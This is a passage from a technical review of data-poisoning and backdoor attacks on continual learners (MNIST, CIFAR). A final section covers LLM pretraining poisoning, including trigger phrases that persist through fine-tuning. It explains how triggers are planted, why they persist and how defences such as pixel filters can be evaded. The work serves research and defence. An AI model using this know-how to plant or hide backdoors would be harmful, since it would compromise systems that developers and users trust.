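$$\Delta z_k = g\sum_{j \in P} w_{kj}$$

The nine pixels of the 2020 trigger connect to a layer of 400 units through 3,600 weights, less than 1% of the network. Training on poisoned images can change these weights without any penalty from EWC and set a different $\Delta z_k$ for each hidden unit. Clean images have zeros in the corner, so the changes don't affect the network's output on them. EWC may therefore keep all the other weights fixed while training stores the attacker's association in these unprotected ones.

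This would make attacks on EWC look stronger and stealthier than on images whose edges vary. It could also make a backdoor look more persistent. If a clean task follows the poisoned one, the corner weights again receive no gradient, so they stay almost exactly at their poisoned values, apart from any changes due to weight decay or leftover momentum in the optimiser. The same would happen in a network without EWC, so a surviving backdoor would not show that EWC had preserved it. Later tasks could still erase the backdoor by changing the upper layers.

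The derivation also suggests what Umer and colleagues would have found if they had run a control they left out, testing a clean network on triggered images. A clean network's corner weights on split MNIST are still at their random starting values, which lie between about −0.036 and 0.036 with PyTorch's default settings. A square of brightness 0.5 would typically change each hidden unit by 0.03, compared with about 0.2 from the digit itself even before training. The square should therefore barely disturb a clean network, which makes it more likely that the poison caused the damage on split MNIST.

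This argument depends on the network receiving black pixels as zeros. Hsu and colleagues rescaled their images to have zero mean and unit variance, which turns black into roughly −0.42 with the usual MNIST values. The gradient for a corner weight is then no longer zero, and its Fisher value is about 0.18 times that of the unit's constant $b_k$, so EWC would protect the weight to some extent. The argument also fails for convolutional networks, because they reuse the same weights across the whole image and no weight serves only the corner.

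### Adding the square before or after the shuffle

Permutation changes the result because it replaces the black pixels in the corner with pixels from elsewhere in the image. Task 1 of permuted MNIST is usually unshuffled, so the nine corner inputs are black and their weights have zero Fisher values. In task 2, those inputs carry nine pixels from random places, often including parts of a digit. Their weights now affect the network's output, so EWC begins to penalise changes to them.

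By the time an attacker poisons task 5, few corner weights are still free. Even if half of all MNIST pixels were always black, only one input in eight would have received black pixels throughout tasks 2, 3 and 4, and the real share of always-black pixels is much lower.

It also matters whether the attacker adds the square before or after the shuffle. The table compares both options with split MNIST, for an attack on task 5 that targets task 1.

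| Benchmark | Square added | Inputs the square changes | State of their weights before task 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST | In the corner, with no shuffle | The same nine in both tasks | Free, with zero Fisher values |
| Permuted MNIST | After the shuffle | The same nine in both tasks | Mostly penalised, because tasks 2 to 4 used them |
| Permuted MNIST | Before the shuffle | Nine in task 1, almost always a different nine in task 5 | Mostly penalised, because other tasks used them |

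In the last case, the expected overlap between the two sets of nine positions is $9 \times 9 / 784$, or about 0.1 of a pixel, and the sets have a 90% chance of not overlapping. Poison in task 5 would then train almost none of the first-layer weights that the square activates in task 1. Permuted MNIST would therefore make the attack look much weaker than it would be with a trigger in a fixed place.

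Umer and colleagues don't state whether they added the square before or after the shuffle in their 2020 experiments. On permuted MNIST, accuracy on triggered task 1 images was 46 points lower after they poisoned four tasks than after they poisoned one. If the shuffle had scattered the square, the extra poison would have had only a one-in-three chance of training even one of the inputs that the square changes in task 1. That seems unlikely to explain the gap, so they probably added the square after the shuffle. But they used only one network for each attack, so the difference could have another cause.

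On permuted MNIST, a clean network may also react to the square, because tasks 2 to 5 have trained the corner weights on real strokes. The missing control therefore matters more there than on split MNIST, especially for the weak effect of poisoning one task.

Rotated MNIST lacks the protection that permutation adds. Rotating a digit about the image's centre leaves the corners black in every task, and all tasks can share the same ten outputs. This may be another reason Umer and Polikar's 2022 attack on EWC succeeded almost completely on rotated MNIST, while the single-task attack on permuted MNIST did not.

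### Experiments to check the derivation

The first check, which needs no attack, is to train EWC on clean split MNIST and print the Fisher values for the 3,600 corner weights. They should all be zero or close to zero.

To test whether those weights carry the backdoor, the experimenter should use domain-incremental rotated MNIST, where EWC does well with a shared head. The attacker poisons only the last task with a corner square and the false label 0. The experimenter trains normally in one set of runs and freezes the corner weights during the poisoned task in another. If the derivation is right and these weights matter, freezing them should greatly reduce the attack success rate on both the last task and task 1. If the attack still works, the backdoor uses other weights, and the zero Fisher values matter less than the equations suggest.

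A third set of runs could move the square to the centre of the image, where the weights do have Fisher values. The square would then cover part of the digit, so the clean control is essential. On permuted MNIST, the experimenter should run the attack once with the square added before the shuffle and once with it added after, using the same permutations and seeds.

### Defences that depend on a black background

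Black edges can also make a defence look better than it is. Umer and Polikar's faint frame raises black pixels from 0 to 0.03. A filter that sets every value below 0.05 to zero would erase the frame from the black background and change only the faintest edges of the digits. On MNIST, the defence could then appear to stop nearly every attack with almost no loss of accuracy.

The same filter would do little on photographs. Umer and Polikar blended the frame into these images at a weight of 0.01, which changes a pixel by at most 0.01. Most pixels in a photograph are well above 0.05, so the filter would not change them, but it would damage the dark parts. Even on MNIST, an attacker who knew about the filter could evade it by raising the frame to 0.06.

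The optimiser may also make the faint frame unusually easy to learn. Adam, which Hsu and colleagues describe as the usual choice on these benchmarks, adjusts the step for each weight to the recent size of its gradient. A weight connected to a pixel of brightness 0.03 can therefore move almost as far in one step as a weight connected to a pixel of brightness 0.5. If every weight moves by the same small amount $\eta$ in the helpful direction, the frame's 460 pixels change a hidden unit by $13.8\eta$, while nine pixels of brightness 0.5 change it by only $4.5\eta$. On a photograph, the picture's ordinary contents would dominate the gradients of the same weights. The frame still worked on house numbers and colour photographs when the poison came from the target task, so black edges aren't necessary for the attack, but MNIST may exaggerate how easily it succeeds with other kinds of poison.

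Umer and Polikar (2023) proposed a defence against faint triggers in *Adversary Aware Continual Learning*. The defender trains the model with a visible pattern that is meant to overpower the attacker's weaker one. For learners that replay either stored or generated images, they report considerable improvements on class-incremental versions of MNIST and also of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, whose images don't share MNIST's black background.

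According to the abstract, the defender doesn't know the target task, the target class or the attacker's pattern. That makes the defender's job hard, but the abstract mentions no test against an attacker who knows about the defence. Such an attacker could make the trigger brighter or put a copy of the defender's pattern on the poisoned images. Relying on the attacker's need to keep the trigger faint would be especially risky on permuted MNIST, because nine bright pixels scattered through a shuffled digit would look like part of the noise to anyone inspecting it.

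MNIST's black edges have already made one method of detecting adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a trained model, look more effective than it was. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten published detection methods and defeated all of them with attacks designed for the purpose. One method looked for unusual values in an image's principal components, the directions in which a set of images varies. It appeared to work on MNIST because the altered images had non-zero pixels near the border, where real digits have almost none. The difference disappeared on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner recommend testing defences on more than MNIST and against attackers who know how the defence works.

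An experimenter can look for the same problem before moving to photographs by adding a different faint random background to every MNIST image, in training and testing. This removes the black border but leaves the digits easy to read. The experimenter would then need to measure a new clean baseline and repeat the attack and the defence. If a filter stopped every attack on ordinary MNIST but fails with these backgrounds, its success depended on the black pixels.

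## Repeating the test on harder images and on large models

The MNIST experiments suggest four claims that researchers can check on other data: poison in a later task harms an earlier one, a small share of poisoned data is enough, a backdoor survives further training, and the choice of false label depends on which outputs the tasks share. The attacks on photographs by Umer and Polikar and by Kluss and Bunzel already support some of these claims. Other studies on harder images use different attackers and learners, and they support some claims much better than others.

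### Harming earlier tasks

*BrainWash* (Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues, 2023) attacks learners that, like EWC, penalise changes to important weights. The attacker adds faint noise to the newest task's images, as in the attack by Han and colleagues, but needs less information. The attacker has the current model and the new task's data, but has no data from earlier tasks and does not know how the learner prevents forgetting.

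The attacker first reconstructs rough substitutes for the old images, by adjusting the pixels of an image until the model assigns it to a chosen old class. The attacker then looks for noise $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\delta}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} L_t(w(\delta)) - \eta\,L_T(w(\delta))$$

where $w(\delta)$ stands for the weights after training on the noisy images of task $T$. $L_t$ is the loss on the reconstructed images of old task $t$, and $L_T$ is the loss on clean images of the new task. A "reckless" attacker sets $\eta$ to zero and ignores the new task. A "cautious" one uses a positive $\eta$, so that an operator who checks the new task sees good accuracy. The attacker simulates plain training, one step at a time, without the penalty that the real learner uses. Abbasi and colleagues report that the noise still increased forgetting in a range of regularised learners on three datasets.

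Each task in these experiments has its own output head, so the results show that poison can harm an earlier task through the shared hidden layers, which is probably how the 2020 attack on split MNIST had to work. They don't show that a trigger learned in one head transfers to another, because the attacker designs the noise directly against the old tasks.

Split MNIST with separate heads, where EWC's accuracy is near 99% without an attack, would be a good test of BrainWash. Permuted MNIST would be a poor one, because the attack's reconstruction step favours smooth images, in which neighbouring pixels are similar, and shuffling the pixels removes that similarity. If the attack did little damage on permuted MNIST, this could be due more to bad reconstructions than to a robust learner.

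*Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* criticises attacks that assume access to several tasks or to the model, since someone who supplies data for one task would rarely have either. It lists the 2020 MNIST study among those that need several tasks. The study's sustained and short-term attacks do need several, but its acute attack poisons a single task with that task's own images and never uses the model. The acute attack does require the attacker to alter test images, which is a demanding assumption.

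The paper's single-task attacker only blurs training images and leaves their labels correct. The main experiments are class-incremental, and their results are averages over five runs. The table gives final accuracy (in per cent) on split CIFAR-10 when the attacker poisons the third of five tasks. Learning without forgetting (LwF) trains the model to reproduce its own earlier outputs while it learns a new task.

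| Learner | Blurred images in task 3 | Tasks 1–2 | Task 3 | Tasks 4–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LwF | None | 62.3 | 50.2 | 63.9 |
| LwF | Both classes | 59.1 | 39.9 | 65.4 |
| LwF | One class | 43.8 | 41.9 | 50.2 |
| EWC | None | 11.6 | 20.0 | 24.0 |
| EWC | Both classes | 15.0 | 4.2 | 29.5 |
| EWC | One class | 3.7 | 16.7 | 24.9 |

Blurring one class harmed LwF's performance on other tasks far more than blurring both, although it altered half as many images. According to the paper, the model learns to separate blurred images from sharp ones instead of learning what the two classes look like, and this also impedes later learning. In a network trained on all ten classes together, the same blurring harmed performance only on the poisoned classes.

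As on class-incremental split MNIST, the clean EWC learner had already forgotten most of tasks 1 and 2, so its results are hard to interpret. When the experimenters strengthened LwF's protection of old knowledge, the damage to earlier tasks grew from 3.1 to 7.1 points, perhaps because the learner remembered more of them to begin with. The damage to later tasks fell from 12.6 to 7.4 points.

When an otherwise unprotected learner stored 2,000 images, the attack no longer lowered its accuracy on tasks 1 and 2, which was 73.9% without poison and 74.7% after the attacker blurred all of task 3. But its accuracy on ordinary images from task 3 fell from 74.8% to zero. During task 3, every new image was blurred and every stored one was sharp, so the model could probably use sharpness to recognize old classes. The paper notes that its single-task rule guarantees clean stored images, which a real operator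 could not assume.

### How much poison is enough

The blurring attack's results contradict the claim that a small share of poisoned data is enough. On CIFAR-100, the strongest version altered every image in half of the poisoned task's classes. Altering 80% of the images in those classes was much less effective, and the paper reports negligible damage below about 90%, even with the heaviest blur.

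A backdoor needs less poison because clean images don't contradict the link between the trigger and the false label. With blurring, any sharp images left in a class expose the model to the features that the attacker wants it to ignore. A 1% budget for a backdoor therefore can't be used to estimate the budget for other attacks.

Even for backdoors, poisoning the same share of the data can have very different effects. *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* tested many learners with 5% of every task poisoned. All of them used a vision transformer (a large image network) already trained on ImageNet, a big collection of photographs. The table gives attack success rates, in per cent, for three learners that store old images. "Square" is a small white patch in the corner, and "latent" is the Latent Task Backdoor.

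| Learner | CIFAR-10, square | CIFAR-10, latent | CIFAR-100, square | CIFAR-100, latent | Tiny ImageNet, square | Tiny ImageNet, latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ER-ACE | 52.10 | 25.40 | 0.84 | 11.20 | 1.01 | 68.10 |
| GEM | 47.22 | 18.20 | 2.45 | 14.50 | 2.93 | 20.25 |
| DER++ | 33.59 | 15.56 | 40.66 | 42.12 | 22.11 | 29.80 |

With ER-ACE, the square succeeded on about half of the triggered images from CIFAR-10 and on almost none from the other two datasets. One difference is that the CIFAR-10 tasks had more poisoned images. With the standard training sets, 5% is 500 images in a CIFAR-10 task but 250 in a CIFAR-100 or Tiny ImageNet task, and these learners saw each image only once. The number of poisoned images can't be the whole explanation, because DER++ learned the backdoor on all three datasets.

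These figures come from one run each, and some of the other results look unreliable. A learner with a fine-tuning defence scored 39% on CIFAR-100 without poison and between 74% and 77% with it. Poison is unlikely to improve accuracy that much, so the runs may have differed in their settings or been very unstable. For one attack on Tiny ImageNet, two learners have the same accuracy and success rate to two decimal places, which suggests a copying error. The table is a reason to test several learners and datasets, but it can't establish which learner resists backdoors best.

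### Whether a backdoor survives clean tasks

Abbasi and colleagues credit Umer with showing that a backdoor remains effective after the model learns new tasks. The MNIST attacks by Umer and his co-authors can't show this, because they all poisoned the last task.

Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, directly tested whether backdoors survive training on later tasks. They planted three established kinds of backdoor in the first task of split CIFAR-10 and then trained an LwF learner on clean tasks. All three worked at first but failed after two or three more tasks. Maps of the parts of a dog photograph that most influenced the model show why. The trigger had the most influence at first, but the dog's face later replaced it.

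Split MNIST could give the opposite result for a trigger in an always-black corner, because clean training leaves the weights connected to that corner unchanged. Photographs have no such unused pixels, so a backdoor that survives on split MNIST may disappear on CIFAR-10.

Guo and colleagues then looked for parts of a network that change little during later training. Over ten runs on split MNIST, the weights moved between tasks by an average of 3.93 with EWC and 9.52 with A-GEM, which replays old data instead of penalising weight changes. This fits the argument that EWC could preserve a backdoor, but this experiment did not measure whether a trigger survived.

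They also trained an A-GEM learner on split CIFAR-10 and used the Fisher information to pick 200 neurons that mattered for the first task. Over the next four tasks, the weights of these neurons changed by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.36 for 200 neurons picked at random. The tasks relied on largely separate neurons, with at most 6.4% overlap between any two tasks.

Their persistent attacks tie the trigger to such stable parts of the network. In the Blind Task Backdoor, the attacker tampers with the code that calculates the loss and never sees the training data. In the Latent Task Backdoor, the attacker controls the training of one task, while the operator trains the model honestly on the others. Guo and colleagues report high success rates for both attacks across six learning methods and three datasets.

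Backdoors can therefore survive in continual learners, but these attackers can do more than submit poisoned images. Together, the two results suggest that an ordinary backdoor planted only through poisoned data fades on photographs unless the attacker designs it to last. The experiments in the table above don't test this, because their attacker poisoned every task.

### Defences and the choice of false label

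The single-task paper proposes checking the model after each task. The operator compares the model's average internal activity on the new task's data before and after training, and measures how quickly the difference grows as more layers are included. The difference tends to grow faster for poisoned tasks. If the growth exceeds the largest value seen for an early task known to be clean, the operator restores the old weights and skips the suspect task.

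This check detected 80% of tasks in which the attacker blurred every class and 60% of those in which the attacker blurred half of them. The reported overall accuracies, 92.3% and 86.2%, do not match the paper's description of a test set with 92% clean tasks. They fit a test set of about 45 clean tasks and 20 poisoned ones, with one false alarm. If 92% of tasks were clean and the error rates stayed the same, about a quarter of alarms would be false for the attack on every class, and three in ten for the attack on half of them.

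The defence in the dynamic-expansion paper gives each task its own small network, called an expert, on top of the fixed vision transformer. The tasks share no trainable weights, so training on later tasks can't change earlier experts. This removes the main way a later poisoned task could harm an earlier one. The only remaining way is to change which expert handles an image.

Separate experts did not stop backdoors by themselves. Over three runs on CIFAR-100 with the square trigger, the attack success rate was 27.5% with the expert architecture alone and 0.08% with the full defence. The defence divides the images of each class into two groups by their features and flags the more compact group as suspicious, because images with the same trigger tend to resemble one another. It then relabels some of the flagged images and returns them to training. This last step had no measurable benefit. Without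 it, accuracy was 91.4% instead of 91.2%, and the attack success rate was 0.14% instead of 0.08%.

Before the grouping, the defence flags every image whose label does not belong to the current task. In one detailed experiment on split CIFAR-10, the false label was always class 0, which occurs only in the first task. If the main experiments also used one false label throughout, this check would have flagged all the poison in four of the five CIFAR-10 tasks, nine of the ten CIFAR-100 tasks and 19 of the 20 Tiny ImageNet tasks.

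A harder test would take the false label from each task's own classes, as Umer and colleagues did on split MNIST. The label check would then find nothing, and the defence would depend on the grouping. Permuted MNIST doesn't suit this defence, because a network trained on photographs would extract little from digits with shuffled pixels.

The comparison with other learners is also uneven, because the new defence trained for six passes through each task's data and the others for one. The extra training may account for part of its much higher accuracy. The paper acknowledges that it did not cover attackers who adapt their poison to avoid detection.

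### What the theory proves

*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* analyses learners that, like EWC, balance the loss on the current task against a penalty for moving away from the previous weights. It examines whether the error approaches zero as the number of tasks grows. This depends on how many tasks the attacker poisons, how much the data may change in each, and whether the changes have a consistent direction or average out to zero.

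| Poisoned tasks | Allowed change per task | Direction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant fraction | Limited | Consistent | No guarantee |
| A constant fraction | Grows at least as fast as the number of tasks | Either | No guarantee |
| A fixed number | May grow without limit | Either | Error approaches zero with the paper's detection method |
| A constant fraction | Limited | Averages out | Error approaches zero |

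A model with a single weight is enough to prove the first result. Let $w^*$ be the correct value, and suppose the attacker adds the same amount $\Delta$ to the label in every task. After task $t$, the error is

$$w_t - w^* = c_t\,(w_{t-1} - w^*) + (1-c_t)(e_t + \Delta)$$

Here $e_t$ is random noise with an average of zero, and $c_t$ is a number between 0 and 1 that grows with the strength of the penalty. If the penalty is so strong that the starting value's influence never fades, the learner can't reach $w^*$ even without an attack. If the penalty is weak enough for that influence to fade, the average error approaches $\Delta$. For example, when $\Delta$ is 0.5, a weight that should be 2 ends up at 2.5 on average.

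The attacker in this proof poisons every task, so no clean data remains from which to learn the correct value. The proof does not cover an attacker who poisons, say, one task in ten, although the paper's definition of a frequent attack includes that case.

Besides a linear model with one correct set of weights for all tasks, the positive results assume that the attacker changes labels but not inputs. An attacker who can't change inputs can't add a trigger, so these results don't cover backdoors. The result for a fixed number of poisoned tasks also concerns long sequences. With $K$ poisoned tasks out of $T$ and a chance $\varepsilon$ that the guarantee fails, the bound on the error is proportional to

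$$\frac{K^2}{\varepsilon\,T}$$

For 10 poisoned tasks out of 100, $K^2/T$ is 1, which is not small, so the bound doesn't guarantee that the detection method will work. The method still succeeded in the paper's experiments at that size, which is encouraging evidence.

In the same experiments, iCaRL, which stores examples, resisted occasional attacks better than EWC but did worse under frequent ones. The paper attributes iCaRL's weakness under frequent attacks to its lack of a penalty on weight changes. Frequent attacks would also put more poisoned data among its stored examples. Repeating the experiment with those examples protected from poisoning would separate the two explanations.

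### Language models trained in stages

Developers also train language models in stages. They pretrain the model on a very large body of text, fine-tune it to follow instructions, and may update it again later. These stages resemble a task sequence, but they differ greatly in size, and the same abilities matter in all of them.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make a model of any of these sizes produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The largest models had more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the poisoned documents were a much smaller share of their data, but the attack worked about equally well. In fine-tuning, they also found that the number of poisoned examples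 mattered most.

This is a reason not to apply percentages from MNIST to larger datasets. If an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned examples rather than a fixed percentage, the percentage it needs falls as the dataset grows, and "1% is enough" describes only the dataset in the experiment. The finding covers simple behaviours and models of up to 13 billion parameters, so other behaviours may need more poisoned examples.

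MNIST experiments can test the same question with little compute. An experimenter could add 250 triggered images to permuted MNIST tasks with 6,000, 20,000 and 60,000 clean images, and train for one pass through each. If the success rate stays the same, the number of poisoned images matters more than the share. The single pass is essential because, under a fixed schedule of 5,000 batches, each poisoned image would recur more often in the smaller tasks, and the experimenter couldn't separate the effect of the number of images from the effect of repetition. The experimenter would also need to check the clean baseline, because one pass through 6,000 images may not teach the model the digits well.

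To test whether poisoning survives later training, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data and then fine-tuned the models as chatbots. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect after fine-tuning. An attack that makes the model produce gibberish survived even when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned.

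Ordinary backdoors on split CIFAR-10 lasted only two or three tasks, but this may not conflict with the result on large models. The CIFAR-10 tasks are equal in size, so three later tasks involve three times as much training as the poisoned one. Fine-tuning a large model, by contrast, involves far less training than pretraining it. A claim that a backdoor survives should therefore state how much clean training followed, as well as how many stages.

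### Features with no MNIST counterpart

A digit classifier gives one of a fixed set of answers, so the experimenter can count how often it gives the attacker's label. A language model can respond with any text, so the experimenter has to define success before the test, for example as gibberish or a particular false statement, and apply that definition to every response. Such outputs have no accuracy floor, and some clean models also produce the unwanted text occasionally, so the experimenter has to compare the attacked model with a clean model that receives the same triggers.

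Open-ended output also changes how false labels can affect a model. All training stages use the same vocabulary, so the model can produce a phrase learned in one stage at any later time, whereas separate heads on split MNIST may block the attacker's answer. Domain-incremental permuted MNIST is a closer comparison because its tasks share one head, although its only possible answers are ten digits, which the experimenter knows in advance.

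Pretraining makes it harder to get a clean baseline for a large language model. An MNIST network starts from random weights, and the experimenter can train a clean copy with the same seed in minutes. Few researchers can pretrain a large language model twice. Researchers who start from someone else's model can only compare poisoned and clean versions of the later training stages, and can't rule out that the original model was already poisoned.

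Data filtering can remove some of an attacker's poison before training. Developers remove duplicates and low-quality text, and a filter might delete most of a set of similar poisoned documents. A study should report the number of poisoned examples before and after filtering. In the MNIST experiments the two numbers are equal, unless the experimenter adds a filter as a defence.

Regression tests repeat old questions after each update to check whether any ability has got worse. A developer who keeps these questions can notice ordinary forgetting, just as an operator who keeps a few old images can. Forgetting attacks may therefore be easier to notice in language models than the MNIST literature suggests. The tests would probably still miss a backdoor, because the old questions don't contain the trigger.

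### An order for follow-up tests

The tests below are ordered from least to most compute. Each changes one part of the experiment, which limits the possible explanations for a failure.

1. Poison one early task and follow it with at least three clean ones, on both split MNIST and split CIFAR-10. Measure the attack success rate after every task, with and without protection against forgetting. This would show whether black borders make backdoors look more durable than they are.

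2. On CIFAR-10, take the poisoned images from the current task instead of the target task. Umer and Polikar's replay attack on these photographs used target-task images. This test would show whether a trigger learned on unrelated pictures can harm an earlier task outside MNIST.

3. Keep that attack fixed and compare a shared output head with separate heads. If the success rate falls sharply with separate heads, the attack depends on shared outputs, and results from one type of system should not be applied to the other.

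4. Vary the number of poisoned images and the amount of clean data independently. The result would show whether a budget measured on a small task should carry over to a larger one as a count or as a percentage.

5. Compare attackers with different knowledge under the same limit on pixel changes: one who adds random noise, one who uses BrainWash, and one who has the old data. The gaps between them would measure what access to the model and to old images is worth, which comparisons between published studies can't do.

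6. Add a defence and tell the attacker how it works. Give all learners the same number of training passes, choose false labels from within each task, and use several seeds. This would separate a defence that detects poison from one that benefits from extra training or an obvious label.

7. Fine-tune a small language model in several stages, with a fixed number of poisoned examples in one of them and clean data in the rest. After each stage, run the triggered prompts on the poisoned model and on a clean copy, and repeat the regression tests. This would cover open-ended answers and staged training at a cost that still allows repeated runs.

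8. Repeat the language-model test at three or more sizes, with the number of poisoned examples held constant. Two sizes can show a difference, but a third is necessary to see whether the trend continues. The amount of clean fine-tuning should vary too, since a backdoor that survives a short update may not survive a long one.
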